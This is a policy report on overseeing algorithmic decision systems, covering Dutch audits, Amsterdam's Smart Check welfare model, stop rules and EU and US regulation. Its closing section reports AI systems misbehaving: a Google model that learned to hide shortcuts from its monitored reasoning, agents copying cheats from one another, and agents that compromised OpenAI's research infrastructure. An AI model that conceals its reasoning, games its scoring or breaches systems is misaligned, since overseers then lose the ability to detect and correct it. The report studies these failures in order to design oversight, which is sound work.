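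The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) applied the framework. The auditors chose the nine by analysing risks, according to the court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), so the two-thirds failure rate is not an estimate for government as a whole. They also warned that withdrawing an algorithm has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

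The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems they were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% of the systems were in the public register. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The figures came from the organisations themselves, and 167 of the systems were still experimental.

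These audits found problems, but there is less evidence that organisations then fixed them. The data protection authority said that "very little has changed" since the childcare scandal, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (February 2026) reported faults in the tools used to predict reoffending. Government might have done even worse without audits, but nobody has a comparison to test this.

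### Choosing an auditor

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Live systems and colleagues, unless managers restrict the scope | Weak if the auditor reports to whoever runs the system | Days to months |
| Contracted | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who pays, sets the question and controls publication | Weeks to months |
| Public | Often legal powers to demand documents or testimony | Strongest, within a remit and budget | Months to years |

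The Dutch case shows the trade-offs. Palmen needed only a few months to reach a conclusion but could not make her managers act on it. PwC interviewed 38 people and obtained digital records from 53, but the ministry set its questions, and it took nearly seven months to establish what had happened to one memo. The data protection authority could demand evidence, but its report came more than three years after the tip-off. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights waited about five months for its first set of data. Public auditors may also lack staff. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) notes that local authorities use most of the public sector's AI systems, while the councils, audit offices and ombudspersons who supervise them have limited capacity and expertise.

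The claims office could have an internal auditor who reports to its board and may contact the regulator directly. A contractor could do the yearly audit if the board chooses the firm and publishes the report in full. Both should keep their evidence in a form a public auditor can reuse, which would shorten delays like the months Dutch investigators spent waiting for data.

### Audits triggered by events

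A serious objection to yearly audits is that if the provider retrains the model every quarter, the audited version is replaced within three months. A harmful change that is equally likely to occur on any day will, on average, have been in place for six months when the next audit begins. By then the claims office will have processed 120,000 claims.

The office can therefore agree in advance on events that start a smaller audit:

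- The total change since launch passes its limit.
- The provider replaces the model, or the weekly test on closed claims gives unexpected results.
- A law, deadline, penalty or staff target changes, even if the software stays the same.
- A drift alarm continues for a second month, or reviewers catch fewer planted errors.
- A court, ombudsman or regulator finds against the office in a case that involved the system.
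- An employee reports a concern in writing, or complaints about one subject double.

The auditor uses the loop map to find the paths that the event could affect, then traces 60 relevant claims from before the event and 60 from after it. This should take only weeks, because the auditor doesn't need to audit the rest of the loop.

Palmen's memo was close to an audit of this kind. She wrote it two days after the Netherlands' highest administrative court ruled against the tax authority in the same case. But she had no reader outside Toeslagen to whom its managers had to reply.

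Yearly audits are still necessary because slow drift may not trigger any of these events. They also go out of date more slowly when they cover the whole loop. The data protection authority obtained eight versions of the Dutch model's scoring table from a period of about three years, but the "all or nothing" repayment rule stayed in place throughout, until the court changed course in October 2019. A yearly audit of the loop would have found that rule every time.

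An office can also avoid triggering an audit by failing to record the event that would have started one. The yearly auditor should therefore look for events that should have led to an audit but didn't, and start by asking staff what they reported and who answered.

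## Deciding who can stop the system and when it must be reapproved

An audit finding changes nothing unless somebody has the power to act on it. On the claims office's map, nobody was responsible for more than three of the ten paths, so everyone could truthfully say they weren't responsible for most of the loop. The office therefore needs one named owner who answers for the loop's combined effect on claimants and can change or suspend any part of it, including the targets and the letters.

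A system's owner should be able to stop the use of its score. But the owner usually wants the system to succeed, so someone who gains nothing from its use should decide whether it may continue. A welfare pilot in Amsterdam shows how hard that decision can be, even for an organisation that has tested its system carefully.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were making these selections, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

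The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those with a score above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from people staff had already chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of these training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

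The team then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated other measures for the first version of the model too:

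| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. If the share of applications that deserve investigation differs between two groups, a model that wrongly flags any applications cannot equalise all four measures, so choosing among them was a decision about values.

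The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Among applicants with errors, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse among applicants without errors. In tests of the new version, most of the difference between the two groups had disappeared.

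In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing applications that deserved an investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because live applications deserved an investigation far less often than those in the training data. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

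Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### What the pilot showed

The city's own summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

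The accounts differ on how the pilot worked. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. In the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. In the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the model labels an application and an employee then checks it. Checks by an employee who has already seen the label can't show what caseworkers would have done without it. The city could have avoided this problem by leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers alone.

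The reversal of the bias may also be partly due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six, even if the model treated both equally. To detect it reliably, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications. (If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same 22% difference would occur by chance only about one time in 30.)

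Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have been about long enough under the first of these assumptions. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, believed that no adjustment could make the system acceptable. For example, equalising the results across nationalities might still leave migrant women worse off, and correcting that might still leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off.

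Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, raised a different objection, that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers, whose screening the city had also found to be biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Berkers is right that an organisation which stops a system is also choosing what replaces it, and should test the replacement just as carefully. But this doesn't address de Zwart's objection to profiling applicants at all, however well the model performed.

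### Fixing the conditions in advance

Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot can provide certainty, so even a fair model would have failed this condition. A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, under which an organisation suspends its use of a system. A usable rule specifies a measure, a limit, the number of cases needed and a person who must act. If the organisation sets the limit after seeing the results, the project's supporters and opponents will argue about the limit.

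Amsterdam at least measured the problem and stopped within months. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) reports that Rotterdam gave up the model after outsiders had exposed racial and gender biases that fell most heavily on migrant mothers in deprived areas. The paper argues that someone could have identified these biases before launch by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. A limit on bias would not have stopped the model any sooner, because nobody was measuring bias, so a missing measurement has to count as a reason to stop.

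To stop the system, the organisation also needs a fallback that it can still run. The claims office's 800 score-selected checks find about 240 errors a month. Suppose the office would find 100 if it chose those checks using the list of warning signs that investigators relied on before the score. Each month without the score would then leave about 140 more errors undiscovered, some of which leave claimants underpaid. If the office had lost the list and had to choose every check at random, it would find only 40 errors. The office should keep the list up to date, have every investigator work from it one day a month, and check which groups the list selects.

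### Approval that lapses

If approval lapses after a year, those who want to keep the system must gather evidence that it works, whereas if approval has no end date, anyone who doubts the system must gather enough evidence to justify stopping it. This matters in a feedback loop because the people with doubts often can't get the data, and because the system may have changed greatly since the board approved it.

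Renewal could become routine. This is less likely if each renewal requires new results from random checks and planted errors, compared with those at launch, and if the reviewer changes each year. A useful system might also be shut down because someone cancelled a review meeting. Allowing a single short extension would solve that problem.

The people who decide on renewal should not benefit from continued use. This excludes the claims manager, whose performance review depends on the hit rate, and the provider, who would lose a contract. It may also exclude a director who has promised savings from the score. A stake can also make someone too quick to stop a system. Groot Wassink told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot with "enormous bias". Such criticism is proper democratic accountability, but it can make a politician more afraid of a visibly biased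 model than of equally biased caseworkers whom nobody is studying.

### Rules for the claims office

The office could put its rules on one page:

1. The deputy director owns the whole loop and names a substitute for absences.
2. The owner, the internal auditor and the manager on duty can each suspend the score and its flags immediately. Only the board's review committee can restart them.
3. Nobody whose pay, budget or contract depends on the score may sit on the committee.
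4. When a measure reaches the first limit below, the owner explains why in writing to the committee within ten working days, and the provider may not retrain the model until the committee accepts the explanation. At the second limit, the owner suspends the score the same day.

| Measure | Explain | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Any group's share of score-selected checks, compared with launch | Up 10 percentage points | Up 20 percentage points |
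| Average sum that a finding corrects, compared with launch | Down by a fifth | Down by a third |
| Planted wrong flags that investigators catch, out of 50 a quarter | Fewer than 42 | Fewer than 38 |
| Flags that change in the weekly test on 200 closed claims | 10 | 20 |
| Payments wrongly stopped for the same reason in a month | 2 | 5 |
| Random checks not done | One month | Two months in a row |

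5. During a suspension, investigators choose claims from the list of warning signs and continue the random checks. Staff pay any claim that only the score or a flag was holding up.
6. Before a restart, the owner must identify the cause, show that the corrected system passes its tests, and review the claims affected.
7. Approval ends after 12 months, when review time has fallen 20% since launch, or when the provider replaces the model, whichever comes first. Unless the committee has renewed it, the IT department switches the score off. The committee may grant one extension of 30 days.
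8. The office publishes every suspension, restart and renewal within 14 days, with reasons. Only the committee can change these limits, after hearing from a panel of claimants.

These thresholds are invented, but the office can calculate their effects. If investigators still catch 90% of wrong flags, they will catch fewer than 38 of 50 by chance only about once in 1,000 quarters. If their true catch rate has dropped to 70%, the rule has a 78% chance of suspending the score in any one quarter. The earlier update raised group A's share of checks from 50% to 80%, and the limit on a group's share would have caught this in the update's first month.

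A limit should be stricter where errors do more harm and looser where the fallback is poor. An office that could find only 40 errors without its score would have good reason to tolerate more faults in the score, which is another argument for keeping the fallback working.

### Correcting the system or revising its aims

In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways organisations respond to errors. In single-loop learning, people correct an error without changing the aims and assumptions behind their work. In double-loop learning, they also question those aims and assumptions. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees does the equivalent of single-loop learning, while someone who asks whether 20 degrees is the right temperature has begun double-loop learning.

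Nearly everything in the rules above is single-loop. The reweighting of Smart Check was also single-loop, because it changed the model to fit a definition of fairness the city had already chosen. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, thought all the protocols had hidden larger questions on which the city had no policy, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, which would use similar technology for a different aim.

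Stopping a system isn't necessarily double-loop learning either. IJmker worried that colleagues would consider the matter settled once the pilot ended, and Amsterdam went back to its old screening without having answered those questions.

An organisation must be able to revise its values, or it will be stuck with its first mistakes. But values can also drift when people adjust a standard to whatever the system produces. Suppose that the claims office's score keeps giving group A an extra 12 percentage points of the checks, above the first limit of 10. The office then raises the limit to 15. Four questions help to tell whether this is a legitimate revision:

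| Question | Legitimate revision | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The committee responsible for the commitment to equal treatment | An analyst who changed a dashboard setting |
| On what evidence? | Random checks showed that group A's claims contained more errors | The alarm kept going off |
| In public? | The office published the old limit, the new one and the reasons | Only the analyst's team knew |
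| What say did those affected have? | The claimants' panel objected, and the committee answered before it voted | None |

The evidence must come from random checks or another source that the score does not influence, because checking group A more often would by itself raise the number of errors recorded for that group.

The test concerns procedure, so a legitimate revision can still be a bad one, and an analyst's quiet adjustment may be sensible. Its results in practice are also mixed. Amsterdam officials gave clear reasons for their choice of fairness measure, but council members learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. The decision to end the project meets the test better, because elected politicians made it in public, with advice from welfare recipients on record. Its weak point was the evidence, which the city itself called inconclusive. The public register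 also lagged behind. Its entry, last edited in September 2025, marked the model as out of use but still included the claim that the model was better than staff at judging applications.

### The EU's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act has an explicit rule on feedback loops. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also take measures against any such loops. It is unclear whether the rule covers a model that its provider retrains every quarter and issues as a new version. It also might not cover a loop that runs through staff targets or shorter deadlines.

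Two other articles deal with the people in charge. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system safely. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* gives deployers duties of their own:

- They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
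- They must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. Several of the claims office's paths take longer than that, so it should keep them longer if privacy law allows.
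- They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

The legal duty to suspend a system applies when an office has "reason" to think there is a risk, but it gives no numerical threshold. An office that sets its own thresholds is less likely to argue for months about whether it has such a reason.

Article 72 of the Act requires providers to have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a benefits score could count. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The authority then has seven days to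 take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 73*. These deadlines suit sudden failures, but a loop that disadvantages a group a little more each quarter may never produce an incident on a particular day.

As of December 2026, most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14, 15 and 26:

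| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as employment and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

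Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The two articles are in a different chapter and are not themselves named in the postponement.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a system lawfully on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A public benefits office that buys a scoring system in 2027 and doesn't change its design could have until August 2030 to comply. By then, the office's targets, forms and staffing might have changed many times.

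### American rules and data protection law

US federal agencies must already follow a stricter rule and safely discontinue any "high-impact" use of AI that does not comply with minimum practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, set these practices in its memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that uses such as detecting fraud in government services qualify. Agencies had 365 days to document that they follow the practices. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), the memorandum dates from 3 April 2025, so that period ended in April 2026.

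Before launch, an agency must test the system and assess its impact. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named individual signs to accept the risk. After launch, monitoring must be able to detect changes in both the system and the context in which it is used. People affected must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

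The memorandum also has gaps. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them, so a project like Smart Check might have been exempt. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Approval of the system itself doesn't have to be renewed every year, although the agency must periodically update its impact assessment.

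The Chief AI Officers who decide when an agency may skip a safeguard also have to promote AI adoption, which makes them a poor choice for that decision. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, quotes an official fact sheet that describes their role as "change agents and AI advocates".

The General Data Protection Regulation also already applies in Europe. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 35 requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, and to review it where necessary, at least when the risk changes. The claims office could include that review in its yearly renewal. DLA Piper observes that data protection law and the AI Act increasingly lead to the same practical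 expectations, and advises organisations to analyse patterns in how staff override a system.

### Individuals, teams, works councils and outside boards

Laws mostly assign oversight to individuals. An individual can act quickly and can't blame a committee, but the experiments on automation bias show how easily one person accepts a wrong output.

In many hospitals, clinical teams already oversee important decisions. *'Team-in-the-loop' organisational oversight of high-stakes AI* (2023) finds that these teams rely heavily on explaining their decisions and questioning one another, supported by professional training, professional bodies and legal liability. Introducing AI can disrupt this process, because a colleague can ask a doctor for reasons but may get no useful explanation of an AI system's score. The study does not measure whether teams catch more errors. Teams can also come to accept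 a fault together, as NASA's engineers did before the Challenger accident.

Works councils, which represent employees, are well placed to notice when a target changes how people use a system. The AI Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. German law also gives works councils a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. There is little evidence on how well works councils detect faults in AI systems. Because their duty is to staff, they might reasonably resist planted errors or detailed logs, even if these would protect claimants.

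The best evidence here on outside boards comes from Amsterdam. Its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop Smart Check. The council called the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed several variables, including age, but continued the project for another 20 months. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved it. The people at risk of investigation were the most sceptical of those consulted, and the pilot ended partly because of the kind of discrimination they had feared. This doesn't prove they understood the model better than the others did, because they objected to its purpose and might have opposed any version. The city has since discontinued the council.

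A serious objection to adding more bodies is that each may rely on the others. Suppose a reviewer with sole responsibility has a 60% chance of noticing a fault, and so misses it 40% of the time. Three equally careful reviewers, working independently, would all miss it 6% of the time. But if each makes less effort because two others are looking, and has only a 25% chance of noticing it, all three will miss it 42% of the time, slightly more often than the single reviewer.

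The claims office can reduce this risk by giving each body a different task. A team of investigators could review difficult flags, the works council could examine the effects of targets, and the claimants' panel could judge whether the letters and delays are acceptable. The owner would still be responsible for the whole loop and would have to reply to each body in writing by a fixed date. If the owner rejected an objection, the review committee would see both the objection and the reply before deciding whether to renew approval.

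## When AI agents do and check an organisation's work

Three human reviewers can let a fault through because each relies on the other two. AI agents can fail together because they may all be copies of one model. Suppose the claims office has one agent assess every claim, a second check the assessments, and a third write a weekly summary for the manager. If the first agent gets a benefit rule wrong, the second will probably get it wrong too if it runs on the same model.

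In an invented example, the agent doing the work makes 100 errors a month. Half are slips, such as misreading a payslip, and half are misunderstandings of a rule. A checker built on a different model catches 80% of each kind. A checker built on the same model as the agent also catches 80% of the slips, but only 10% of the misunderstandings, and adding a second copy of that checker catches no more misunderstandings.

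| Checkers | Errors left with separate models | Errors left with copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 20 | 55 |
| Two | 4 | 47 |

The two copies would agree about nearly everything, and the manager could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy. Separate models are better, but the table overstates how much better, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can share mistakes. The office would still need people to check some claims at random.

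Agents also shorten the cycle. In the runaway example, the forecast for housing claims rose from 10 errors per 100 to 99 in five retrainings. With quarterly updates, this takes 15 months, which leaves time for an alarm that needs seven months of data. If agents retrained the model every week, and the rest of the office reacted as quickly, it would take five weeks. The office would have to run its checks on each new version instead of on fixed dates.

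Meanwhile, people see less of the work. The manager reads the third agent's summary of what the other two did, and a mistake that all three share won't appear in it. Somebody should regularly check a few randomly chosen lines of the summary against the original files.

### How much AI companies' models do

AI companies have gone furthest in having agents do and check their work, because they use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its experience in *When AI builds itself*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the assessment's main figures. OpenAI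 describes its own agents in *Research acceleration*, published later that month.

| Measure | Result | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic | Counts lines, not their value |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Anthropic | Overstates the gain in productivity, as the company says |
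| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity with AI, October 2026 | About 12 times as high | The Indian Express | Comes from informal polls and interviews |
| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | The Indian Express | Uses the company's own index of benchmark scores |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours, October 2026 | 46%, up from 23% in March | OpenAI | Averages very different kinds of work |

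The fourth row is the most informative because it measures the models the work produced, rather than the amount of work. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

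People still direct this research. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's earlier figures, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

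Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, as METR discloses, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable for some details, but a company could use it to withhold almost anything. Readers have some protection because METR was allowed to say that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it.

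In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A threshold is a poor rule for deciding when to stop if experts with access to internal data can't tell whether a system has crossed it.

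### Checking lags behind production

An organisation can speed up its work safely only if its checks speed up too. The evidence so far suggests that AI helps much more with the work than with the checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These tasks have answers that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

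Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects to estimates like the 27-hour figure because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and internal data from OpenAI and Google show that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research. If so, people still interrupt and correct agents often, which is good for oversight. But somebody has to notice that a correction is needed, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix.

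Anthropic has found that human code review slows its work, the same pressure that reduced review at the company with 802 developers. It now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on old code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. This is a benefit because good engineers had missed all of those bugs. But people wrote the old code, and Claude now writes most of the new code, so the test doesn't show how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

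Some of the evidence about Claude also depends on Claude's own judgment. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time.

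To check whether this judge simply favours models, Anthropic ran the test again on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a good choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which is evidence against a blanket bias towards models. The test can't rule out a mistake that the judge shares with the other models. Checking for that would require a different kind of judge, such as people who don't know which suggestion came from a model.

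One Anthropic employee described how it feels when this way of working breaks down: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is one person's account, but it meets the standard used earlier for a loss of oversight, because the employee could no longer explain the work.

### Google's training error

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to check whether a model is doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this monitoring went wrong. Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning.

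Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone relying on the model's written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even as that reasoning became a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

A signal used for monitoring loses value once someone trains the system on it. This case of Goodhart's law is troublesome because the organisation loses the measure it would use to notice the problem. Google could count the shortcuts the model didn't mention only because it could identify them without relying on the model's own account. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

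The account covers one training run, and the effect may be larger or smaller in other models. It is still stronger evidence than the usual thought experiments, since nobody set out to produce the result. It also shows that a mistake in the set-up can defeat a policy against training on a signal. The claims office could make the same mistake by marking down its agents whenever their notes mention a document they haven't read. The notes would soon look better, whether or not the agents read more documents. The office should list the signals it uses for monitoring and ask the provider to confirm, for each new version, that none of them affected training. It should also compare the notes with something the agents don't write, such as the system's record of which documents they opened.

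### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a workspace may copy one another's bad work as well as the good. Suppose the claims office scores its agents on how many assessments they finish, and one raises its score by skipping the payslips. Other agents that see its assessments accepted may start to skip the payslips too.

Whether cheating spreads depends partly on how many agents see each piece of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three other agents can see it and each has a 40% chance of copying a cheat. Each cheat then leads to 1.2 more on average, so cheating tends to grow. If only two others can see it, each cheat leads to 0.8 more, and the chain dies out after about five agents on average.

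So the layout of a team matters as well as the honesty of each agent, and testing agents one at a time would miss the problem. A rejected cheat may still spread if other agents can see it. If the claims office's checking agent sends back an assessment that skipped the payslips, the other agents should no longer see it as an example. The office could remove the assessment from their shared workspace and restart the agents that had already seen it, then plant a harmless cheat to test whether this works.

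The actual chance of copying could be much higher or lower than 40%, so an office would have to measure it on its own agents. It would also need to know how often the first cheat occurs and whether anyone would accept it. If software records every document an agent opens, some cheats won't succeed. But if agents work together for months and keep notes from one task to the next, a bad habit has more chances to spread.

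### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

Agents shorten the feedback cycle, so one response is to restore some delay. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two such measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He was responding to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people directing or understanding the process.

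The first measure is Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The second measure delays pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the aim was better security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay.

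The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much difference these measures would make. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates it. Research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers learned while they waited. The estimates for the waiting period are longer, but assume that the company keeps it up for every new model:

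| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are all medians of very wide ranges, from a model of events that have never happened. Still, a simple calculation helps explain why a wait delays research by less than its full length. During the 14 days, researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them 1.25 times as fast, they do in 14 days what would take 11.2 days with the new model, so they lose 2.8 days. If it would make them twice as fast, they lose seven. A wait therefore causes more delay when each model is a bigger improvement on the last.

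### The case for and against such pauses

The training delay was supposed to improve security, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't measure how serious they were, but if even a few were serious, the delay was useful regardless of how much it postponed any future capability. Lifland, who would prefer a full pause, also values the 14-day wait as practice. A company that has never held back a new model may find it hard to do so for the first time in an emergency.

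Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This pause came after the harm had occurred, whereas a routine wait gives people a chance to look for problems first.

Critics say the waits are much too short. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay, and far less if research continues on the older model. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and an agreement with China, because the United States' lead is much shorter than that.

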